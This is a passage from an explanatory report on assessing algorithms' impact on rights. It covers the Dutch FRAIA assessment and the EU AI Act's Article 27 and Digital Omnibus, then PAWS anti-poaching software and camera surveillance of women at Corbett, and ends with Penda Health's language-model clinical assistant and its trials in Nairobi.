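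The more serious the intrusion on a fundamental right, the stricter the later steps. In one of the guide's examples, a blood bank uses data about people's sexual behaviour to decide who may donate. This seriously intrudes on privacy, so the blood bank may do it only with weighty reasons, good evidence that the method works and a careful search for alternatives. Risk profiling by race is so serious that it can almost never be justified. An app that uses anonymous data to steer cyclists away from crowded streets is much less serious. Cyclists can easily ignore it, so it matters less if it works only moderately well.

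Teams also have to consider problems that existed before the algorithm. Under that rule, a team in Amsterdam would have had to discuss its caseworkers' bias as well as the model's. Gerards and colleagues are less confident about assessing chatbots and other generative AI, because an organisation that buys such a model usually cannot find out what data it was trained on, and a tool with many uses has no single aim to judge it against. They advise teams to define concrete uses first and assess those.

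### Fifteen pilots

The assessment was still little known two years after its launch, so in 2023 the ministry paid for guided trials. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis et al., 2024) covers 15 of them, run by Utrecht University and the National ICT Guild, a government team of IT specialists. Seven municipalities provided eight of the cases. The others came from the tax administration, the military police, the education inspectorate, the digital identity agency Logius, two provinces and the Open State Foundation, whose trial was unfinished when the report came out. Some of the algorithms were already in use, while others were only planned.

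The organisers first invited only municipalities to take part, but got too few applications. They widened the call to other public bodies and still struggled to fill the places. Some organisations had never heard of the assessment or felt no urgency about it. Others had no suitable algorithm, or could not tell whether what they had was an algorithm. Several wanted to take part but had no staff to spare until 2024.

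The standard format took five hours, usually spread over three days. This was more than enough for many cases but too little for others, especially where the team still had important choices to make. Groups ranged from three to twenty people. In large groups a few people did the talking, and one participant admitted that they had been told to attend and didn't understand why. In very small groups nobody was left to ask critical questions. The organisers could not agree on an ideal size.

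Participants liked hearing how colleagues from other disciplines thought, and those who had come as sceptics were "always positively surprised". They also had many complaints:

- The process was slow, and finding a time when everyone could attend was hard.
- Some questions were irrelevant or open to several readings, and many people could not tell "public values" from "fundamental rights".
- Nobody knew when an answer was good enough, because the assessment set no standard for one.
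- The list of roles was confusing. Organisations thought they needed everyone on it, doubted the value of some roles, such as a citizens' panel, and missed others, such as a data protection officer in every session.
- Outside developers found the sessions instructive but time-consuming, and would have to charge their clients for the hours.

The pilots are weak evidence that the assessment protects anyone. The organisations volunteered, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most. Utrecht University, which developed the assessment, also guided about half the pilots and co-wrote the report on them. Above all, the pilots collected opinions about the sessions. Testing whether the assessment reduces harm would require following the algorithms afterwards and comparing them with similar ones that were not assessed.

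### The risk of box-ticking

Straatman and colleagues themselves warn that the assessment can become a "checkbox". Some organisations require it before they deploy an algorithm, so a team that wants to go ahead has a reason to write whatever lets it proceed. They insist that the assessment is an aid to discussion. In their view, a team that concludes that an algorithm affects rights disproportionately has reason to change or stop it, but a favourable conclusion does not mean that the team should go ahead. For the same reason, they consider the assessment insufficient as a tool for accountability.

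Yet in the Government of the Netherlands' interview *FRAIA in Action*, Straatman names "accountability documentation" as one of the FRAIA's main benefits. The two statements are compatible only if the document is a record of how a team reasoned, not proof that it reasoned well.

Completed forms give a better idea of how well teams reason. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), of the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, examined ten for the interior ministry. They graded the answers to all 57 questions on each form by whether they addressed the question and fitted the rest of the document, but could not check whether the answers were true.

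| Part of the 2021 version | Complete | Adequate | Incomplete | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Why | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| 2. Data and algorithm | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| 3. Use | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| 4. Rights test | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |

Four of the ten forms were of high quality. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just keywords. Several teams wrote "very open" when asked how open they could be about the algorithm. Some teams, when asked about the quality of their data, named the person who checked it but left out what that person had found. On three forms, it was unclear what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve, which makes it hard to judge whether the algorithm is necessary.

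Of the steps in the rights test, teams most often left necessity incomplete, mainly because they had not looked into alternatives or ways to reduce the system's impact. When asked about effects on citizens, they also tended to answer from the organisation's point of view. Discussion across disciplines worked fairly well for the earlier parts of the assessment but was less useful for the rights test, where participants soon returned to their own interests and sometimes focused on the rights the algorithm would support. Most of the organisations had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford to hire a specialist.

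The true picture may be worse, because only five of the dozens of organisations the ministry invited sent in forms, perhaps those most confident in their work. Blijden and colleagues stress that ten forms are too few to support general conclusions.

They nevertheless defend the assessment because a good conversation can still produce a poor form. All five organisations said that it had started an ethical discussion they had rarely or never had before. That is a real benefit, but it helps affected people only if the discussion leads to changes. Teams often found it too late to ask why they needed an algorithm that was already running, and it was not always clear who should act on the results. According to Straatman's interview, Rotterdam has a simple remedy. The city screens every algorithm to see whether it needs the full assessment, and a named person signs off on the results and is accountable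 for them.

### The 2026 revision

The ministry released a new version in February 2026. Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026) presents it as a response to experience within government and to the EU's AI Act. The old document had 95 pages, about three quarters of which were explanation. The new one is a 52-page form with a separate guide, a split that Straatman had suggested. Symbols mark the questions that also matter for the EU assessment, and organisations do not have to redo completed assessments.

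The form is now shorter but has no fewer questions. By a simple count it has 68 before the closing part, though no team has to answer them all. The questions about how the algorithm was developed differ for learning systems and fixed rules, and a team can skip the steps from seriousness to necessity if specific legislation or case law already gives a clear answer. The rights test has grown from seven questions to sixteen, while the technical part has shrunk. This shift looks sensible, since the old forms were weakest on rights.

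Blijden and colleagues finished their draft before the new version came out, so their figures do not show whether it works better. A better form also cannot fix some of the causes they identified. For example, a clearer question about alternatives will not help a team that has no time to look for them, or no lawyer who can judge the answer.

### What Article 27 requires

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices and sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants, mark exams or decide on welfare benefits. Article 27 requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use the system. This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, banks and other companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, and insurers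 that use it to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, are exempt.

Blijden and colleagues list what the assessment must contain:

1. the processes in which the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose;
2. how long and how often the deployer will use it;
3. the categories of people and groups it is likely to affect;
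4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
5. how people will oversee the system;
6. what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaints procedure.

The deployer must then notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and submit a completed template. The EU's AI Office must develop that template. A deployer may rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, but must update it when the facts change.

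The list requires a deployer to describe the risks and plan for them. Unlike the Dutch rights test, it does not require the deployer to show that the system works, that no milder method would do, or that the benefits justify the harm. Amsterdam could have filled in all six items for Smart Check without discussing whether a phone call would have been enough. The EU Charter still requires any limit on a right to be necessary and proportionate, so a disproportionate system remains unlawful even if the deployer has completed the Article 27 assessment.

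The Dutch assessment also covers more systems, because it applies to algorithms that are not AI. The town's debt rule would probably fall outside Article 27, since people wrote the whole rule and the software uses no machine learning. Article 27 is stronger in one respect, because the deployer must notify an outside authority of the results. However, the deployer does not need the authority's approval.

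### The Digital Omnibus

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the European Parliament and Council adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act and two other regulations. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a notice by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the publication date as 24 July, and the law took effect three days later. Several of the law's changes matter for rights assessments.

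The duties for high-risk systems covered by Article 27 of the AI Act now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Systems intended for public authorities and already in use by that date have until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly before then. For other older systems, such as a bank's credit-scoring program, the duties begin only if the design changes significantly. The legislators also explain that once one unit of a system is lawfully on the market, later units of the same model are exempt too. A bank that buys an old model in 2028 may therefore never have to assess it.

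The second change concerns overlap with the data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. A deployer must still carry out a rights assessment, but may now refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them in, and the AI Office's template must allow for this.

To assess whether a system disadvantages an ethnic minority, a deployer may need data on ethnicity, which privacy law tightly restricts. A new Article 4a allows deployers to process such data in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that they restrict access and delete the data afterwards. However, they are not obliged to look for bias.

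Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain documents kept under the Act from the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the deployer if necessary. These bodies can also ask the deployer directly if other laws give them that power.

### The dispute over the delay

Parliament and Council justify the delay by pointing to late preparations on their own side. The technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready, and neither were many of the national authorities. They argue that applying the duties on time would have raised costs considerably and endangered their "effective entry into application". They also maintain that the changes do not lower the level of protection.

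European digital rights groups reject this. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), to which Access Now, Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch contributed, calls the law a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply" and concludes that the Commission should never have proposed it. EDRi fears that legislators will now routinely use omnibus laws to reopen existing protections. In *AI Omnibus*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) objects that people will go without protection they need in the meantime, and expects providers to rush non-compliant systems to market. The exemption for older models gives them a reason to do so.

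Like the rights groups, Francine Cunningham of the law firm Bird & Bird criticised the procedure, telling Euronews (2025) that the omnibus route bypasses the usual impact assessments and consultations. It is awkward to use this route to postpone a duty to assess impacts. The legislators did consult the EU's data protection authorities and cite consultations with stakeholders, but ECNL wanted a proper impact assessment and public consultations.

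The argument about missing standards is fairly strong for companies that build high-risk systems, because they need to know what counts as accurate or secure enough. It is weaker for Article 27, because a city can list the people a system will affect and set up a complaints procedure without a technical standard. Dutch public bodies have been doing harder assessments since 2021. Still, deployers depend on information from providers, whose duties start on the same later date, and the ten Dutch forms suggest that many organisations would have been badly prepared in August 2026. The delay will help them prepare only if they use it to hire and train people.

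There is a good case for reducing duplication. The Dutch organisations complained about writing the same information in several documents, although they disagreed about whether to merge the assessments. Blijden and colleagues found that the privacy assessments they received were all reasonable to excellent, even where the rights assessment was hasty, so referring to the privacy assessment may well improve the rights assessment. But teams may rely too heavily on the privacy assessment because they know how to write it. It can establish that a welfare office stores its data safely, but it may contain little about whether an applicant can contest a decision or whether one group faces more needless investigations.

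### Are rights still limits once a team starts weighing?

All these assessments let an organisation restrict a right if it has good enough reasons. That seems to conflict with treating rights as values to respect, as the imaginary tax office did when it set a numerical limit on unfairness. The Dutch test sets no such limit and ends by weighing the right against the reasons for restricting it.

Courts use a proportionality test to decide whether a state may limit a right. They apply its steps in a fixed order and weigh the measure's benefits against its harm to the right only at the end. A measure fails before then, however large its benefits, if it has no legal basis, destroys the essence of a right, does not serve its aim, or if the state could achieve that aim equally well with a less intrusive measure. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no exceptions.

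Proportionality therefore differs from subtracting harms from benefits, but it is also less strict than a ceiling. The tax office's Program A found 50 more frauds than Program B but was much harder on honest taxpayers from one minority. Its defenders could argue that B is not an equally effective alternative, so the choice would depend on the final balance, where the seriousness of the harm matters. According to the Dutch guide, unequal treatment on grounds such as race, even if indirect, needs very weighty reasons. Finding 50 more frauds is unlikely to be enough. The office would reach the same decision as with its ceiling, but through a judgement that someone else could dispute.

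The Omnibus, for example, bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. Because the ban restricts freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, the legislators had to justify it. They name the rights it protects, including dignity and private life, and point out that it covers only realistic images and exempts images made with consent. Providers whose systems are not intended to produce such images need only take reasonable and adequate precautions. A reader can check each of these points, but the legislators only assert their conclusion that the restriction is proportionate.

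The final balancing step is also the weakest point of the Dutch assessment. Gerards and colleagues have teams translate rights into "interests" and weigh them against cost savings and efficiency. They concede that this weighing cannot be wholly rational, because no objective measure exists for comparing such different things. Taken alone, this step is close to the formula that the tax office should have avoided, and the team is free to choose how much a unit of unfairness counts.

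Rights work as limits because of the steps before balancing, above all the necessity test, which teams most often left incomplete. If a team never looks for a milder method, a system that should have failed this test can proceed to balancing. When the court in The Hague struck down the legal basis for SyRI, judges with no stake in the system weighed fraud detection against privacy. In an impact assessment, the organisation that wants the system does the weighing, usually without the affected people present.

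## Anti-poaching software, forest cameras and the people nearby

Software that plans patrols against poachers affects people who neither commission nor use it, chiefly the villagers beside the park. But it meets a real need. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Social Impact*, report that at one point only 60 rangers were patrolling Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, which covers almost 4,000 square kilometres. Rangers there remove more than a thousand snares a year. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) is a program for deciding where so few rangers should patrol.

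### How PAWS plans a patrol

In *PAWS*, Fang, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) treat poaching as a Stackelberg security game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. The rangers decide how often to patrol each part of the park. The poachers watch the patrols, then set snares where they expect to gain most. In 2007, police at Los Angeles airport began using the same mathematics to schedule patrols.

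Suppose a park has two sites, whose wildlife is worth 10 and 5 to a poacher, and one patrol that can cover one site a day. A poacher who meets the patrol gains nothing. If the patrol visits a site with probability *c* and the wildlife there is worth *v*, a poacher at that site gains *v*(1 − *c*) on average.

| Patrols at the first site | Poacher's expected gain, first site | Poacher's expected gain, second site |
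|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 5 |
| Half the time | 5 | 2.5 |
| Two-thirds of the time | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The rangers do best by spending two-thirds of their days at the first site, which leaves the poacher an expected 3.3 a day at either site. If they visited one site more often, the other would become more attractive to the poacher. The patrols also have to be random. A fixed cycle of two days at the first site and one at the second would keep the same proportions, but a poacher who had worked out the cycle would always go to the unguarded site and average 6.7 a day, twice as much.

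A real park has thousands of sites, and nobody knows what each is worth to a poacher, so PAWS estimates the risk from records of past patrols. The version tested in *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) divides the park into one-kilometre squares and relates past signs of poaching to features such as slope, animal density, distance to rivers, roads and villages, and recent patrols. A snare proves that someone poached in a square, but rangers who find nothing may have missed a well-hidden one. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a set of models, each of which ignored empty records from squares that rangers had patrolled less than a certain distance. A planner then searches for routes that start and end at a ranger post and where rangers are likely to find the most snares. It produces a set of these routes, each with a probability.

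The two-site calculation leaves out villagers. The full system treats a village as a map feature, like a river. The planner scores a route by the snares it is likely to uncover, so the score doesn't fall if a patrol turns back a woman who is lawfully gathering firewood. The score is also the same whether the poacher sells ivory or hunts wild pigs to eat.

Including villagers in the calculation could change the best patrol schedule. Suppose each patrol at the first site turns back six firewood collectors, and each patrol at the second turns back none. The best plan in the table would then turn back an average of four people a day. If the park set a limit of three, the rangers could spend only half their days at the first site, and the poacher's expected gain would rise to 5. The park might do better to keep the schedule and tell its rangers to let lawful collectors pass. It can consider either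 option only if it knows about the collectors.

### What the field tests showed

The designers of PAWS consulted rangers, and some of the designers went on patrol in Malaysia. They needed to, because the first version treated the ground as flat and unobstructed. In a three-day test at Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park in 2014, one route crossed a body of water, and the rangers walked around the edge. In Malaysia, a route included a climb so hard that the patrol went another way. Fang and colleagues rebuilt the program around ridges, streams and old patrol tracks, which animals, poachers and rangers all tend to follow.

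Floridi and colleagues cite the flat-terrain mistake as a reason to deploy in small steps. They also criticise the program for offering rangers no alternative route. The rebuilt version gave planners about 12 routes to choose from, which helps before a patrol sets out but helps less once the rangers are in the forest with a printed map.

Rangers found 0.86 signs of human activity per kilometre across 130 kilometres of PAWS patrols in Malaysia, compared with 0.57 on earlier patrols. Fang and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair because the earlier patrols were part of a tiger survey. Later tests were better. In an eight-month trial at Queen Elizabeth, rangers visited 27 areas that the model had rated as high or low risk. Perrault and colleagues report that the rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre in the high-risk areas as in the low-risk ones.

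Xu and colleagues then sorted areas at Murchison Falls and at Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia into three levels of risk. They chose areas that rangers had seldom patrolled and did not tell the rangers how the model had rated them. The table shows the number of patrolled squares where rangers found signs of poaching.

| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, November to December 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
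| Murchison Falls, January to March 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, December 2018 to January 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, February to March 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | none |

The Srepok results are more convincing because the rangers put similar effort into each group. In the first trial at Murchison Falls, rangers walked 71.6 kilometres in high-risk squares and 12.6 in low-risk ones. Xu and colleagues take the extra walking as a sign that the model's predictions match the rangers' instincts, but it also gave the rangers more chances to find something. They found signs of poaching in one square for every 12 kilometres walked in the high-risk group and one for every six in the low-risk group. This measure is imperfect too, since a square counts only once however many snares it holds.

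In the first month at Srepok, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with the usual 200 or 300. Part of the increase may have come from searching neglected areas. Xu and colleagues warn against comparing a trial with past months because patrols change so much. Srepok, for example, had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016. They also report that patrol plans that avoid squares where the model is unsure detect 30% more snares on average, but they calculated that figure from the model's own predictions, not from snares found in the forest.

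These trials tested PAWS's predictions, so they do not show whether random routes keep poachers from anticipating patrols, whether poaching declined, or how patrols treated the people they met. The developers nevertheless planned to build PAWS into SMART, the software that rangers in more than 800 protected areas used to record their patrols.

A later project, *Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025), plans pilots at Murchison Falls and in Nigeria's Cross River National Park. It would keep patrol effort similar across the risk groups, removing the main weakness of the earlier Murchison trials. Its developers intend to hold workshops with rangers if the pilots succeed. Perrault and colleagues start each project by trying to understand the problem "from the perspective of the decision-making agent", which in a park means the ranger. They list fairness as "an emerging concern".

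### Cameras and drones at Corbett

A study of the Corbett Tiger Reserve in northern India shows what can happen to people whom nobody consulted. The programme there was separate from PAWS, and not all of its technology was AI, since camera traps simply take a picture when something passes and rangers can fly a drone by hand.

Trishant Simlai, a social scientist at the University of Cambridge, spent 14 months around the reserve between October 2018 and December 2019 and interviewed 270 local people, including many women. He and Chris Sandbrook published the results in *The Gendered Forest* (2024), where they argue that cameras and drones "extend the patriarchal gaze of society to the forest".

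Women from the villages go into the forest for firewood and herbs, and many stay there for hours to escape violence or drinking at home. They sing as they work, which strengthens their friendships and keeps elephants and tigers away. When they see a camera, they don't know who may be watching or listening, so they talk and sing more quietly. This makes them more likely to surprise a dangerous animal. A tiger later killed one of the women Simlai had interviewed, though this doesn't show that a camera contributed to her death.

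Nobody intended the cameras to silence the women, and Simlai thinks nobody could have foreseen it. Other harms were deliberate. Rangers flew drones over women to frighten them out of the forest, although the women had a legal right to collect what they needed there. A camera trap photographed a woman relieving herself, and local men shared the picture on social media. Inquirer's *Wildlife monitoring tech used to harass, spy on women in India* (2024) reports that she was autistic and that villagers destroyed nearby cameras in response to the incident.

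Weak control over the pictures made such abuse easy. In Mongabay India's *Trishant Simlai on challenging the exploitative nature of conservation surveillance* (2025), Simlai says that even the lowest-ranking forest staff can see camera-trap data and most of them are on good terms with men in the villages. An outside expert told Science Media Centre Spain that the humiliation could turn communities against the state, which would harm conservation too.

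The study covers one reserve, so it cannot show how common such abuse is, and the university calls it a worst case. Simlai complained to Mongabay India that headlines implied the state had ordered the cameras so it could spy on people. The forest department accused him of violating his research permission. He replied that the permission was for a separate study of its staff, and that he needed none to interview villagers outside the reserve. Neither dispute is a reason to doubt what the women told him, and other researchers have told him that the same thing happens at their sites.

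AI could make this kind of watching much easier. Someone looking for pictures of women has to search thousands of images by hand, whereas software can quickly pick out the images with people in them. Perrault and colleagues describe SPOT, a companion project to PAWS that automatically detects people in thermal video from drones. A figure in a thermal image may be a poacher or a villager on the way home. In Kenya's Maasai Mara, rangers already use drones on routine patrols and can follow suspects who run, according to Xinhua's *Drones, cameras sharpen wildlife protection in Kenya's Maasai Mara* (2026). They also use drones to find elephants near villages and guide them back to the reserve, which protects the villagers and their crops.

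Detection software could protect people's privacy by deleting every picture of a person before staff see it. The women at Corbett fell quiet because they did not know who was watching, so deletion would help them only if they knew about it and believed it was happening. Simlai points out that forests, unlike shopping malls, have no signs telling people about the cameras. Munish Kumar, a local activist, told The Independent that photographing women without telling them about the cameras invades their privacy.

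### Letting communities define the good

Elizabeth Bondi, who led the work on the anti-poaching system SPOT, and Lily Xu, who led the anti-poaching tests at Srepok, have since argued for a different way of working. In *Envisioning Communities* (2021), they and their colleagues maintain that the community a system affects must decide whether that system serves the social good.

Bondi and colleagues take their standard from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who ask what people are really able to do and be. Sen and Nussbaum call these real freedoms "capabilities", and a legal right alone does not provide them. The women at Corbett still had a right to collect firewood when the drones came, but they were less able to use it. Adding up the project's benefits could hide that loss if enough tigers survived. Bondi and colleagues would call a project socially good only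 if it took concrete steps to widen the capabilities of everyone in the affected community. A project that saved tigers but left the villagers as they were would not meet this standard.

The team should identify every affected group at the start, bring in at least one member of each, compensate them for their time and keep consulting them. The community helps choose the aim and judges the result, and its representatives can end the project, a power that Amsterdam's Participation Council lacked.

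Bondi and colleagues imagine a community that accepts elephant hunting and designers who want to prevent poaching. They advise researchers to find such differences early and to end the project if discussion does not resolve them. That would prevent outsiders from imposing a system, but it doesn't settle whether the hunting should continue. Elephants cannot take part in the discussion, and people elsewhere also have a stake in whether the species survives. A community's consent is a good condition for putting cameras where its members live and work, but it is less convincing as a complete definition of what is good.

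Communities also disagree among themselves. When a friend asked Simlai whether researchers would now need permission from villages and their assemblies, he answered, "Yes, of course!" But men dominate the villages around Corbett, and an assembly could approve cameras that women fear. Bondi and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that a majority might vote for a polluting factory that would ruin the lives of the few people beside it. They prefer moderated discussion that gives due weight to the most vulnerable and aims for decisions everyone can reasonably accept. At Corbett, the local women's union that invited Simlai to speak about his findings would be a better place to start consultation than a village assembly.

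Bondi and colleagues warn that participation can also be a formality, or a way of taking people's knowledge and giving nothing back. They want contributors to receive pay or other compensation, and credit in publications. They phrase their guidance as open questions to keep it from being used as a checklist. They admit that this approach takes far more time and money than AI research usually allows. A conventional experiment may take a week to prepare, while a field deployment can take months or years, and reviewers seldom give matching credit for the extra work. Simlai describes similar pressure in conservation, where consent is an afterthought in short projects built around counting tigers.

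Who has the power to end a project is a useful test of whether participation is real, because an outsider can check it. But that power does little for people who cannot safely use it. Forest officials regard some villages near Corbett as encroachments. Simlai says that if a woman from one of these villages complained about a camera, officials would first ask what she was doing in the forest.

Conservation bodies have begun to respond. Simlai said in 2025 that Fauna & Flora International had asked him to help with guidelines for its projects worldwide, while Indian conservation organisations had stayed silent. In September 2026 the Spanish bird society SEO/BirdLife proposed rules for drones, including no flights below 20 metres and limits on time over nests. *Los drones también pueden espantar aquello que intentan proteger* (H.M., 2026) presents these rules as a way to study animals without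 disturbing them. A similar rule protecting people would have forbidden the drone flights over women at Corbett.

*Rangers reimagine AI in wildlife monitoring* (Eco News, 2026) describes a more encouraging case in northern Australia, where Warddeken rangers and researchers use AI to monitor wildlife while respecting local knowledge. Warddeken is an Aboriginal organisation that looks after its owners' land, so the community has far more control over the cameras than the women at Corbett do.

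### When not to build

Floridi and colleagues accept that AI is often the wrong answer to a social problem, either because another approach works better or because the risks are unacceptable. The Cambridge researchers likewise ask conservationists working in forests to consider whether a less invasive method, such as a survey, could provide the information they need.

A team that starts with a technology is unlikely to reach that conclusion. Bondi and colleagues cite the critic Ben Green, who argues that "AI for social good" leads researchers to make small improvements to existing systems instead of pursuing larger reforms. PAWS is open to this criticism because, although it may well improve patrols, its trials could not show whether fewer people would set snares if they had another source of meat or income.

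Deciding not to build the software also has downsides. Africa's elephant population fell by 30% between 2007 and 2014, mainly because of poaching, and nobody has recorded a tiger at Srepok since 2007. Without PAWS, rangers would still patrol, but they might find fewer snares and treat villagers no better. PAWS should therefore be compared with what the park would do without it, just as Smart Check's defenders compared that system with the city's caseworkers.

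At Corbett, the right response depends on the tool and how it is used. Simlai accepts that conservation needs these technologies, so he does not want a ban. For camera traps, he asks for laws and guidelines, openness about what happens to the pictures, and the consent of the people in them. Rangers should stop flying drones to scare women away from lawful work, since better design would not fix that use.

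Simlai now works with the Van Gujjars, a community of herders whom the authorities have evicted from forests. They are using drones, GPS and satellite images to map the land they claim under India's Forest Rights Act, work they used to do by hand.

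## A language-model assistant in Nairobi clinics

At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, software called AI Consult, which patients never see, checks clinical officers' notes during visits and warns of possible mistakes. Penda, a Kenyan social enterprise, runs 16 clinics with more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. Clinical officers diagnose and prescribe alone, often with no senior colleague to ask. AI Consult runs on GPT-4o, a large language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to reply to almost any request), which Penda pays the American company OpenAI to use.

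### How the warnings work

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Penda introduced in January 2025. The electronic record has five key fields: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Each time an officer finishes one and moves on, the system sends the model everything written so far, along with Penda's standing instructions. These include a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of what deserves each colour of warning. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

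Green appears as a checkmark. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red brings up a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can leave the decision unchanged. In one case, an officer had prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a 17-month-old with diarrhoea, although the laboratory had found no parasites. After a red alert about the drug, the officer removed it and advised rehydration salts and breastfeeding.

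| Feature | Value it protects | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The tool checks every visit automatically | Prevention of harm, fairness | The warning comes too late if the officer writes the notes after the patient has left |
| The officer must acknowledge a red alert | Prevention of harm | Officers stop reading alerts if there are too many |
| The officer makes every final decision | Autonomy | The officer can ignore good advice |
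| Each colour comes with a reason | Explicability | The reason may itself be wrong |
| The model receives no patient identifiers | Privacy | An officer may type a name into the notes |

Penda first considered running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. But by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it. Penda also had to decide how serious a gap must be to turn the warning red. It chose red for missing vital signs but relaxed the standard for incomplete medical histories, because meeting the stricter one would have changed the officers' work too much. In editing the model's instructions this way, Penda was deciding how much risk to accept.

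An earlier version, from February 2024, gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. Penda's quality team audited 100 of its responses and found none harmful. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician panel's review of 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The panel found potentially harmful advice in 115 cases (7.8%), 37 of them major. Officers had at least partly adopted the advice in 67 of the 115. Follow-up found no patient injured by this advice. In 118 cases, the tool had reduced a risk in the officer's own notes. At a rate of 7.8%, an audit of 100 responses should find about eight potentially harmful ones, so Penda's team probably applied a more lenient standard.

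### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 57 officers who had the tool with 49 who did not. They report 39,849 visits in total, though the two groups in their table add up to 39,579. The first month was for getting used to the tool, and the main results come from visits after 1 March.

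The study's 108 outside physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the whole period. They read the notes without knowing which officers had the tool, and scored four aspects of care from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table's last column comes from the paper's "number needed to treat", the number of visits it takes to avoid one error.

| Aspect of care | Relative reduction in errors (95% confidence interval) | Errors avoided per 100 visits |
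|---|---|---|
| Medical history and examination | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 8.8 |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 3.6 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 5.5 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 7.2 |

Together, the relative and absolute figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 50%. The physicians therefore still found a treatment error in about half the visits where officers had the tool. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, the reductions would mean about 22,000 fewer visits with a diagnostic error and 29,000 fewer with a treatment error.

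The physicians could judge only what officers wrote down. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If an officer had always told parents when to bring a child back but began recording the advice only after a prompt, the score would have improved without any change in care. The physicians also often disagreed with one another. Their agreement on whether there was an error was 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Random disagreement would normally hide a real difference rather than create a false one, but it makes the exact percentages less certain.

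Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the visits, and these ratings showed larger improvements in treatment, of 19% and 22%. The researchers suggest that Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it, may explain the difference. Officers who revise their notes to meet one language model's standards may get higher ratings from another without treating patients any better.

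Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, and fewer than 40% answered. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was not a reliable sign of quality either. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the medicines.

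OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis, selected the physicians and employed seven of the paper's 18 authors. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that the company advised on the tool's further development. Critics of corporate "AI for good" object to companies helping to evaluate their own products. In the study's favour, the paper reports finding no clear benefit to patients, and the researchers released their analysis code, but outsiders cannot check the patient data.

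### What happened to the patients

A randomised trial then measured patients' health directly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without the tool between 22 April and 16 July 2025. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. The researchers lost contact with fewer than 1% of patients, so the trial provides much better evidence on health than Penda's routine calls.

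The study's main measure was "treatment failure" within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed more advanced care, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians judged each possible case without knowing which group the patient was in. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

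After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. This estimate favours the tool, while the raw figures slightly favour the control group. Adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. Pipeline, for example, contributed 585 control patients and 90 AI patients, while Kawangware contributed 24 and 329. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, the raw comparison partly reflects differences between clinics. Neither figure shows a clear effect, and the range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

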